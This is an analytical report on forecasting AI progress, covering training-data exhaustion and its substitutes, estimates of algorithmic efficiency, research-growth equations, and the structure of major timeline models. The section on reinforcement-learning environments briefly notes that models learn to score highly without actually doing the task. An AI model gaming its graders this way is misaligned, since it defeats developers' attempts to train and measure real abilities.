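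### Private text and paid experts

A developer short of public text can try to license private text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms together hold about a quadrillion tokens and messaging apps hold about as many, each similar to the upper estimate for the searchable web. Using all of it would triple the stock but delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half. They doubt that developers could use much of it, because users never agreed to have their text used for training, the quality is lower, and the data is split among competing companies.

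Companies' internal records are also hard to get. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, says AI companies usually sell to businesses by promising never to train on their data. Forethought expects AI companies eventually to offer customers enough money to allow training, or to train a separate model for each customer. In the second case, the data would improve that customer's model but would not be added to the developer's general training data.

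Developers also pay people to produce new data. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, estimates that Scale AI, one of the largest data contractors in 2024, had revenue above $1.4 billion that year. According to Forethought, such companies have moved from crowd workers to credentialed experts, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. This work produces examples of skills that web text covers badly, but far too few to replace web text.

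### Synthetic text

Synthetic text, which a model writes for other models to learn from, has no obvious limit on quantity. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compares over 1,000 models trained on ordinary web text, web pages rephrased by a model, textbooks written by a model, and mixtures of these. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. But when the data budget was large, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone.

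If developers need 5 to 10 times less text for the same result, the stock lasts as if it were 5 to 10 times larger. At the rate implied by the private-text estimate, where tripling the stock buys a year and a half, that is worth two to three years. There are several reasons to expect less:

- The comparison was with unfiltered web text, and leading developers filter theirs.
- The largest models had 3 billion parameters and the largest training sets 200 billion tokens, a seventh of what Chinchilla used in 2022.
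- With the training set held at 50 billion tokens, high proportions of synthetic text became less useful as models grew.

*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports more encouraging results on model size. Models trained on its synthetic data beat those trained on the strongest rival synthetic dataset by 3.1 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and 2.6 points at 8 billion. Since both datasets are synthetic, the comparison doesn't show how much human text either can replace.

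Rephrasing also needs human text to work on, and Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Generating synthetic text takes compute too, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* lists it among developers' uses of compute before the final run starts. A projection that relies on synthetic text to relieve a data shortage should therefore subtract the compute used to make it.

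### Reinforcement-learning environments

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The environment is the setting in which the model works, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. In early 2026, Barber and Denain published what they had learned from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers about what these cost:

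| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

They also cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

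Training on an RL task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task at 500,000 tokens each and $15 per million tokens, or $480 each time the task is used. Using it five times over its lifetime would cost $2,400. On these figures, a developer that spent $1 billion on tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would need between $1.2 billion and $12 billion of compute to train on them. Mechanize builds environments, so it has an interest in persuading developers to buy expensive ones. Its estimate also depends heavily on the length of the attempts, and at 50,000 tokens each the lifetime cost per task would be only $240.

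Several people interviewed by Barber and Denain said that the hardest part of increasing supply is making more tasks without lowering their quality, so money isn't the main limit. Models learn to score highly without doing the task, and builders need many rounds of corrections to prevent this. Environments only partly replace human text, since they mostly teach the skills they cover. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities, and Forethought considers generalisation from reinforcement learning "fairly limited" so far.

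### Did the forecast cause the response?

Developers began buying and making substitutes after forecasters warned that text would run out. This is the order of events to expect whether developers acted on the forecast or simply noticed that good text was getting harder to find.

Kang and colleagues cite the 2024 version of the forecast when they explain why interest has turned to synthetic data, which is some evidence that researchers read it. But a citation in an introduction is weak evidence that the forecast caused this interest. Developers of synthetic text also hoped that dense, textbook-like writing would teach models more per unit of compute than ordinary web pages. A public warning also preceded the first forecast. Villalobos and colleagues cite an earlier 2022 essay, which argued that there wasn't enough good text to train a model more than 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla.

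It also isn't certain that a data shortage was the cause. Forethought thinks that limited web text slowed progress in 2025 and that reinforcement learning made up for it. Transformer attributes the pause in pre-training growth to a lack of chips and to developers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. If that is right, developers would have moved to reinforcement learning even with unlimited text. Epoch AI suggested a test based on spending in 2024, when developers spent far more on compute than on data. It expected the reverse if data became the bottleneck. Anthropic's reported budget for reinforcement learning environments is still a small fraction of its compute bill, so by this test data isn't the bottleneck. But the test may miss a shortage of good tasks, because developers would spend little on data if they couldn't find enough tasks worth buying.

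The 2024 revision offers a better way to separate the effects, because it moved the published date by four years without adding to the supply of text. If developers had been following the date, their efforts to find substitutes should have slowed. Spending on environments grew instead, but a few months after the revision OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, which gave developers a new reason to buy tasks. Press coverage may also have obscured the revision. Fortune (2024) reported the new date, but under the heading "A 2- to 8-year cliff" and with a warning from one of the forecasters about "a serious bottleneck".

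Comparing developers would help more to show whether a shortage of text or the forecast of one drives the search for substitutes. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues thought that a single rich company such as Google could probably obtain 100 trillion words, far more than a start-up could. If shortage drives the search, companies with little text of their own should have started first, whereas if the forecast drives it, both kinds of company should have started soon after its publication. Internal budget requests that mention the forecast would be more direct evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

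### Data in forecasting models

Two prominent models of AI progress have no separate data input. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI investment leads to automation and economic growth, measures what AI can do by effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better software. Epoch acknowledges that this leaves out data availability and quality, but argues that few other factors predict progress as well. Much of the evidence for that comes from years when developers still had plenty of unused text.

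The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI could replace the programmers at a leading AI company. In its August 2026 update, Eli Lifland writes that the model implicitly assumes data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress. He says data could hold progress back more or less than this assumption implies, and guesses that modelling data would make his timelines a bit longer, at least where synthetic data is hard to rely on fully.

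The assumption matters if, as Ho thinks, much of the measured algorithmic progress comes from better data. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year and half of that growth, in orders of magnitude, comes from data, efficiency would grow 1.7× a year once the data stopped improving. With compute growing 5× a year, effective compute would then grow 8.7× a year instead of 15×. Forethought expects some slowdown of this kind once training data is as good as the best human experts can make it, because developers can then no longer improve it by collecting what experts already know.

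A scenario that gives only a stock and a date hides most of these choices. It should distinguish, as Forethought does, between the quantity of data, its quality and its coverage, meaning whether it includes the skills in question at all. It should also state the following:

| Assumption | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Quality standard for web text | Filtered web text raised the estimated stock 5× |
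| Number of passes over the text | Repeated passes raised it another 2–5× |
| Degree of overtraining | Moves the 2028 date to 2027 at 5×, or 2025 at 100× |
| Access to private text | Delays exhaustion by at most about 1.5 years |
| Share and type of synthetic text | May cut the text needed 5–10×, or make results worse |
| Supply and price of tasks, and compute per task | Limits how far reinforcement learning can replace pre-training |

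Finally, a scenario needs a rule for how developers change their spending as text becomes scarce. For example, a developer might double its data budget once its training set contains half of the usable stock, or once the published exhaustion date is less than two years away. Under the first rule, the 2024 revision would have changed spending only if the research behind it changed what the developer counted as usable. Under the second, moving the date to 2028 would have postponed the increase even for a developer that had already adopted the new methods.

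## How algorithmic progress is projected

Forecasters can count chips and estimate how much text exists, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency from how much training compute developers need to reach a fixed result, such as a test score. Current estimates of how fast that amount falls range from about 2× to 60× a year, partly because researchers measure different things. To project efficiency when developers change their budgets, forecasters also need a rule for how efficiency depends on the resources devoted to research.

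### Compute for a fixed result

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. It had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that such estimates depend on the performance target. If the target is easy, early models can reach it by using more compute, so efficiency seems to have contributed little. If the target is hard, an early model might never have reached it with any realistic amount of compute, so nearly all of the improvement counts as efficiency.

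Language models add another problem, because they reach the top score on most benchmarks within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's work of December 2025 with researchers at Google DeepMind, combines 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and relates it to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b reflects the quality of its algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation share a training method and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have needed about 6 times as much compute each year (e^(0.297/0.168)), so the central estimate of algorithmic progress is 6× a year.

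Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from only 12 models. It was 0.18 and 0.20 for the first two generations but 0.12 for Llama 3.1. A lower k means compute adds less capability, so better algorithms must account for more of the observed gain. The Llama 3.1 value implies algorithmic progress of 20× a year, and the other two imply 4× to 5×. With statistical error included, the range is 1× to 50×.

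MIRI uses a more direct method. It takes a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of 10 benchmarks, and lists each model that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through these records gives a yearly rate, and MIRI repeats this for a series of scores. For models released from 2023 to 2025, the median rate is 16× and the weighted average is 57×, which MIRI rounds to 60×. Rates for individual scores run from 2× to 30,000×.

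Individual models can distort these rates. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute, which can't be the result of a week's research. One critic suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model caused the high figure. MIRI's analyst recalculated without them and got a weighted average of 44× and the same median.

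### Why the estimates differ

The largest difference is between catching up and advancing the frontier. MIRI measures how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Developers who are catching up already know that the result is possible, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). Neither advantage helps the leading developer go beyond the best existing model. A forecaster could use MIRI's figure to estimate when developers with small budgets will match today's models. But multiplying it by the 5× growth in training compute would imply that effective compute at the frontier grows 300× a year, which MIRI doesn't claim.

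The estimates also cover different stages of training. The most cited one, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024, is 3× a year for pre-training alone between 2012 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes some gains from post-training and estimates 3.5× a year.

| Source | Growth per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2× | Pre-training, extrapolated from small experiments to 10²³ FLOP |
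| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× (95% interval 1.5–64×) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× (95% interval 2–37×) | Compute needed to complete tasks of a given length |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× (1–50×) | Capability of leading models |
| MIRI | 16× median, 57× weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources with figures of roughly 3× to 4×: the pre-training estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, a guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and an estimate of efficiency inferred from the falling price of using models. These sources support one another less than their similar figures suggest.

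The forecasts for the next year are closer together than the headline figures. MIRI's analyst expects catch-up of about 20× over that year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. As a test, he predicted that the smallest training run to score 65 would fall from 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in September 2025 to about 1.9 × 10²³ a year later. The critic, who considers the method unreliable, predicted 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold fall. He also thought this measure overstates real progress, because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks and newer models use more compute when answering.

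### The law of motion

None of these rates shows what would happen if developers spent less on research. For that, forecasters borrow an equation from the economics of innovation, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general:

growth of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is algorithmic efficiency, I is research input (researchers, compute for experiments, or both) and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up when more research happens at once. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because some of the extra work duplicates other research. The exponent φ sets how much harder progress becomes as S rises. If φ is 1, each doubling of S halves its growth rate unless the input increases.

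Suppose the input grows at a constant rate g_I, measured as the natural logarithm of its yearly growth factor. The growth of S can stay constant only if S^(−φ) × I^λ stays constant. S^(−φ) shrinks at the rate φ × g_S, and I^λ grows at the rate λ × g_I. They cancel when

g_S = (λ/φ) × g_I

In the long run, efficiency (S) grows at λ/φ times the growth rate of the research input. If S grows faster than this, progress becomes harder more quickly than the added input can offset, and growth slows toward the long-run rate. If S grows more slowly, its growth speeds up toward that rate.

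For example, suppose research compute is the input and grows 4× a year, while efficiency grows 3× a year. Then λ/φ is ln 3 ÷ ln 4, or 0.79. If developers cut the growth of research compute to 2× a year, the long-run growth rate of S falls to 0.79 × ln 2 = 0.55, which is about 1.73× a year. If training compute growth also slows from 4× to 2× a year, effective compute grows 2 × 1.73, or about 3.5× a year, down from 12×. A forecaster who kept efficiency growth at 3× would expect 6×. Over three years at the new long-run rate, effective compute would grow about 42-fold, compared with the 216-fold growth that forecaster would expect.

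The slowdown is gradual, and how quickly it happens depends on λ. If λ is 1, efficiency still grows about 2.1× a year one year after the cut and 1.8× after three. If λ is 0.5, the rate is still 2.3× after one year. Steady past trends identify only the ratio of λ to φ, which determines the eventual slowdown but not how soon it comes.

The equation also gives the effect of a small change in a developer's plans. Suppose a developer responds to a forecast by permanently keeping its research and training compute 10% above its original plan. Long-run efficiency is proportional to I^0.79, so it ends up about 8% higher, and effective compute ends up 19% higher. A model with exogenous efficiency would include only the 10% increase in compute.

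Uncertainty in S makes estimates of λ/φ uncertain too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that efficiency and research effort both grow 3× a year, which makes the ratio 1. If efficiency grows 10× a year instead, the ratio is about 2.1. They add that dividing efficiency's growth rate by research effort's gives the right answer only while efficiency grows at a steady rate.

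### Forecasting a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues use this equation to estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress. They measure progress by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, such as 50%, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them.

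They make four main assumptions:

- Time horizon depends only on effective training compute.
- Algorithmic efficiency follows the law of motion, with compute for experiments as the only input.
- Compute for experiments and compute for training stay in proportion.
- Time horizon and research and development compute have both grown at constant rates, with time horizon doubling every seven months since 2019.

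Under these assumptions, growth in log time horizon is proportional to growth in log compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of time horizon. The model rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems speed up research without more compute, because labour isn't an input.

If the assumptions hold, log time horizon should rise linearly with log training compute among models trained with the same algorithms, with the same slope for every family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, inferring most time horizons from benchmark scores. One slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after a correction for models that had too much or too little data for their size. Ten times the compute gave roughly 2.8 times the time horizon. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues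 don't regard the test as decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, reported in the press in September 2025, and assumes that FLOP per dollar will keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute growth slows from about 2028. In the model, AI completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. It reaches 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend.

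Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, the remaining growth takes twice as long, so a milestone due at the start of 2029 slips by one year and one due at the start of 2031 slips by three. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a curve that allows for the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data. With that curve, the delay to the one-week milestone at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

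The assumption of constant growth is questionable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the rate of capability growth nearly doubled around April 2024, and cites a possible change in METR's time-horizon trend that year, from doubling every seven months to every four. If time horizon growth sped up while compute growth stayed constant, the two aren't strictly proportional. The evidence for an acceleration is weak, because the method that found it also flagged accelerations in 38% of simulated datasets that had none.

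The forecast also treats OpenAI's plan as fixed. OpenAI has since changed its spending figures several times, and a developer that saw its progress falling behind might raise its budget or move compute between uses. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative and provide an online tool where users can enter a different compute path.

A slowdown could also make existing algorithms less valuable if their savings grow with scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which effective compute is min(S, T) × T, where T is training compute and S rises as algorithms improve. Once S exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer trains on more compute. Cunningham and colleagues also consider another explanation, that developers may have looked for algorithms that work well at large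 scale because they expected to keep scaling. In that case, a long slowdown would give developers a reason to look for other kinds.

### Labour or compute

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their main model. In an appendix, they include human labour, giving it a weight of about two thirds and experiment compute one third. Halving compute growth then cuts time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes OpenAI's staff grows 1.6× a year. If AI systems do the work, research labour can grow much faster, and the effect of slower compute growth then depends heavily on whether labour can make up for a lack of compute.

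Some people argue that better researchers need less compute because they choose better experiments and run them at a smaller scale. Others argue that developers eventually have to test ideas on large models. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5, has said that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale.

Economists express the disagreement in terms of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can keep research effort growing on a fixed stock of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and research effort hits a ceiling however much labour a developer adds. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from how research compute per employee at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014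 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, depends on how compute is counted. With compute counted in FLOP, σ was 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. With compute counted as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The estimates differ because a FLOP got much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment at the frontier got more expensive.

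Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated nearly the opposite split for OpenAI in 2024, with about 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The dataset also has only 27 observations and can't settle the question.

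Each answer implies a different role for AI researchers. Suppose AI systems can replace human researchers, and the number of copies a developer can run grows with algorithmic efficiency. If compute stays fixed, progress feeds on itself under these conditions:

| Relation between labour and compute | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | λ is greater than φ |
| In between (σ = 1) | Labour's weight × λ is greater than φ |
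| Complements (σ below 1) | φ is negative, so new ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, since it would allow explosive growth even with a constant number of human researchers.

In the middle case, AI researchers could speed up progress a great deal, but progress would still depend on compute. Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI of 0.67 for labour's weight and 0.95 for λ/φ. Their product is 0.64, which is below 1, so progress can't sustain itself indefinitely. If AI systems did all the research labour, each gain in efficiency would add to that labour, and efficiency would grow at 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.64), or 2.6 times the growth rate of compute. With compute doubling every year, efficiency would grow about 6× a year, compared with 1.9× if humans did the research and their number also doubled every year. Halving compute growth would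 halve the growth rate of efficiency if AI systems did the research, but would cut it by only about a sixth if humans did it and their number kept doubling.

People may also remain the bottleneck if there are research tasks that AI systems can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this case without compute bottlenecks. Making AI researchers more efficient helps less and less because the remaining human tasks limit progress, while making them more capable reduces the number of those tasks. An analyst who counts only copies of AI researchers would miss this difference.

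### How much research AI already does

Developers have published several measures of AI's part in their research in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues collect most of the measures below, some of them from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure for the share of code comes from *RSI Is the New AGI*, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes the chart of OpenAI's spending.

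| Developer's measure | Reported change | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of code that Claude writes | Under 5% before Claude Code's preview release to 80% | Writing code is only part of research |
| Anthropic: code merged per engineer per day | About 8× from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | More lines of code needn't mean more progress |
| Anthropic: staff's estimate of their productivity gain | About 4× | Self-reported, and very likely too high |
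| Anthropic: how often Claude beat human researchers in research decisions | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic's own comparison |
| OpenAI: share of research compute running coding agents | 100× in six months | A growth rate without the starting share |
| OpenAI: median researcher's daily spending on agents | Near $0 in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | Measures cost, not results |

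OpenAI's figure omits the starting share, which matters because a rise from 0.01% to 1% of research compute would hardly affect other research, while a rise from 0.3% to 30% would take much of the compute that experiments could have used. The share would also help show how much the agents contribute. If a developer divides its budget efficiently, increasing an input raises research effort in proportion to that input's share of spending. With 5% of spending on agents, 1% more AI labour would raise research effort by 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on these shares.

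Outside measures are lower. Technical workers in a METR survey reported productivity gains of 1.4× to 2×. METR also studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that contestants achieved a 33-fold speedup in 82 steps, at roughly 16 hours of human work per 1% gain, and that AI agents had made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. Even if AI made a high share of the easy improvements, that wouldn't show it could make the difficult ones.

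Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to contribute to research for progress to accelerate without more people or compute. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to put models on one scale. On their figures, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency raises a model's score by 6.5 points. If each point raised research effort by 15%, 6.5 points would raise effort about 2.7-fold, enough to produce another 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. If each point raised effort by more than 15%, each efficiency gain would be larger than the last.

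Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Even if Anthropic's staff became 4× as productive over that period, their productivity would have risen only 9% per point. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress hasn't yet become self-sustaining, but they expect the gain per point to be increasing. In a note on the paper, two of the researchers call this link from capability to algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

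The 15% threshold is based on algorithmic efficiency growing 3× a year. If efficiency grows 7× a year and the other values stay the same, the threshold falls to 9%, which the generous reading of Anthropic's survey would just meet. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that effort may be growing faster than the 3× a year Cunningham and colleagues assume.

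## Which drivers the main forecasting models take as given

Models that forecast the date of advanced AI from compute, data and algorithms differ in which drivers they take as inputs and which they calculate. Early models took almost all of them as inputs. Later ones calculate investment or research progress from what AI can already do, so they can represent developers spending more because their AI has become more useful. None of five prominent models published between 2020 and 2026 represents developers spending more in response to a forecast.

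### Cotra's biological anchors (2020)

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Her model has four inputs:

- The FLOP needed to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra estimated this from biology, mainly from how much computation a human brain performs, and divided her probability among six estimates.
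- The rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement. She assumed it would halve every two to three years, up to a limit.
- The FLOP that each dollar buys, which doubles every 2.5 years.
- The most that anyone will spend on one training run. This reaches about $1 billion in 2025, doubles every two years after that and levels off at 1% of the largest country's economic output.

For each year, the model multiplies spending by FLOP per dollar and compares the result with the requirement. It then gives the probability that some developer can afford the run by that year. The median year is about 2050.

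Cotra's model takes all four inputs as given, and the last three depend only on the date. If a model released in 2028 earned its developer a fortune, spending would still double every two years. Cotra also assumed that data would cost little compared with compute, so data never limits progress in the model.

According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's spending and chip-price inputs were close to what happened. She estimated algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, whereas the later estimate was 200%, or 3× a year. She had started from the 2020 AlexNet result and assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a system nobody has built. But AlexNet is an easy target, so the result understates progress at the frontier. Effective compute grew 10.7× a year instead of the 3.6× her inputs implied,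 which compounds to a 230-fold difference over five years.

### Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023)

Epoch AI replaced the biological estimates with scaling laws. Its Direct Approach starts from how much text an expert judge would have to read to tell a model's scientific writing from a human's. The lower the model's loss, the more text the judge needs. Epoch assumed that AI would be transformative once the judge needed between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, a range based on the length of a scientific paper. It then used the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues to work out how much training compute that would take.

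The other inputs resemble Cotra's. Spending on the largest run starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows 2.5× to 3.5× a year. Epoch limits it to a share of world output, between 0.014% and 1.5%, with this formula:

spending = L × (1 − e^(−S/L))

S is what spending would be without a limit, and L is the limit. If L is $100 billion, spending is $9.5 billion when S is $10 billion, $63 billion when S is $100 billion, and $95 billion when S is $300 billion.

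Spending in Epoch's model depends on world output, which Epoch assumes will grow about 2% a year with no contribution from AI. Spending therefore isn't endogenous in any useful sense. With these inputs, the model gives a 57% probability of transformative AI by 2030. Epoch calls the model "fundamentally extrapolative" and says that this result isn't its overall view.

Forecasts can depend heavily on the growth paths they take as given. Epoch had assumed that spending would grow 34% to 91% a year, based on the very largest training runs. In October 2023, it switched to the trend for all significant runs and raised the range to 146% to 246%. At the midpoints of these ranges, and before any limit is applied, the change raises projected spending on the largest run in 2030 from about $2 billion to about $120 billion.

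### Davidson's takeoff model (2023)

Tom Davidson, then Cotra's colleague, kept her method of estimating the compute requirement but calculated much of what she had supplied. He wanted to know how fast AI would go from doing a modest share of tasks to doing all of them, a transition known as takeoff. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a summary of how his model works:

1. Davidson splits AI software and hardware research into many tasks. He supplies the effective compute at which AI can do all of them, and the gap in effective compute between doing 20% and doing 100%.
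2. Effective compute in each year determines the share of tasks that AI can do.
3. That share, together with the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers, determines the research input.
4. Research input raises algorithmic efficiency through the law of motion, which raises effective compute and lets AI do more tasks.

Investment is also endogenous, and rises faster as AI proves useful. In an example with invented figures, developers spend $100 billion in 2026, and spending grows 1.5× a year until AI can do a tenth of all tasks and 2.5× a year afterwards. If AI reaches that level in 2028, spending is $225 billion that year and $563 billion in 2029. If AI reaches it in 2027, spending in 2029 is $938 billion. In Cotra's model, spending in 2029 would be the same in both cases.

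A model that calculates a driver still needs assumptions about it. Davidson's model gave a median of 2043 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Astral Codex Ten, or 2040, according to the AI Futures Project. In 2025 John Crox reran it with Epoch AI's later estimates of growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency, and it gave 2030. The feedback between AI and research was the same in both runs. The date changed because Davidson, like Cotra, had assumed that algorithms would improve much more slowly than Epoch AI later estimated.

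### GATE (2025)

In *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, a single decision-maker chooses all investment. Economists call this figure a social planner. The planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, and AI, which includes chips, data centres, and research on hardware and software. These choices lead to more output in several steps:

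1. Spending on chips adds to the stock of compute. Hardware research makes new chips better, while software research makes the whole stock more productive, including old chips.
2. The planner divides compute between training and running AI systems. More training lets AI do more kinds of task, and running more copies provides more "digital workers" for the tasks it can already do.
3. Digital workers, people and capital together produce output, and the planner reinvests part of it.

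The planner maximises the value of present and future consumption, with future consumption discounted. In the standard version, the planner has perfect foresight, so it knows from the start how much compute each level of automation needs and how much research will improve chips and software, and it can plan the whole path. It will give up consumption today if the chips it buys instead will bring a large enough gain later. The main inputs are the parameters for technology and preferences. Investment, efficiency, automation and economic growth are outputs.

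Adjustment costs stop the planner from building everything at once. Chip supply chains can't expand instantly, so each unit of compute costs more when the planner builds faster. Suppose that adding $100 billion of chips and data centres in one year costs an extra $10 billion, and that this extra cost rises with the square of the amount added that year. Adding $400 billion in one year would then cost an extra $160 billion, while spreading it evenly over four years would cost an extra $40 billion. The planner has to weigh that $120 billion saving against the benefits of having the compute sooner.

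Even with these costs, the planner under default settings immediately assigns 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, well before AI produces much value. Epoch calls this result unrealistic and attributes it to the model's limitations, such as the assumption that AI software can replace human labour in every task without robots or other equipment. Epoch AI's documentation describes GATE's outputs as conditional forecasts that don't represent Epoch's own expectations.

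An optional add-on removes perfect foresight about automation. Investors are unsure how much compute AI needs to do a given share of tasks, and they update their beliefs as they see results. Suppose they think full automation is equally likely to take 10³⁰ or 10³⁴ effective FLOP. A new model then does more tasks than they expected, a result they consider four times as likely if the lower figure is right. Their probability for the lower figure rises from 50% to 80%, and they have more reason to invest. Epoch AI expects this kind of uncertainty to limit large early investments, because investors would lose a lot if the higher figure turned out to be right.

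### The AI Futures Model (2025, revised 2026)

The AI Futures Project models a single leading AI developer instead of the world economy. The forecasters supply two time series: the developer's compute and its human workforce. The December 2025 version also fixes the percentages of compute that go to training, experiments and AI coding agents. The model then calculates the following, with each result feeding into the next:

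| Calculated quantity | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Share of coding tasks that AI can do | Effective compute |
| Coding labour | Human coders, AI agents and the compute they run on |
| Number of experiments | Coding labour and compute for experiments |
| Research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) | Human researchers and, as effective compute grows, AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Experiments and research taste, through the law of motion |
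| Effective compute | Algorithmic efficiency and the training part of the compute series |

The outputs are dates for milestones, such as an "Automated Coder" that can replace a developer's entire coding staff.

The series supplied to the model noticeably affect its forecast dates. With median parameters, the forecast for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the group's earlier model to December 2031 in the newer one. The group attributes about one of those five years to slower projected growth in the leading developer's compute and staff. The rest came mainly from changes in how the model treats AI's contribution to research.

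METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the original model's 33 parameters to 8, which makes the input series easier to see. Staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6× a year until 2029, after which its growth falls from 2× a year in 2030 to 1.25× in 2058. People work only on tasks that AI can't do, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour if AI does half the tasks, and 100 times as much if it does 99%. In the median simulation, AI does 99% of AI research and development in 2032.

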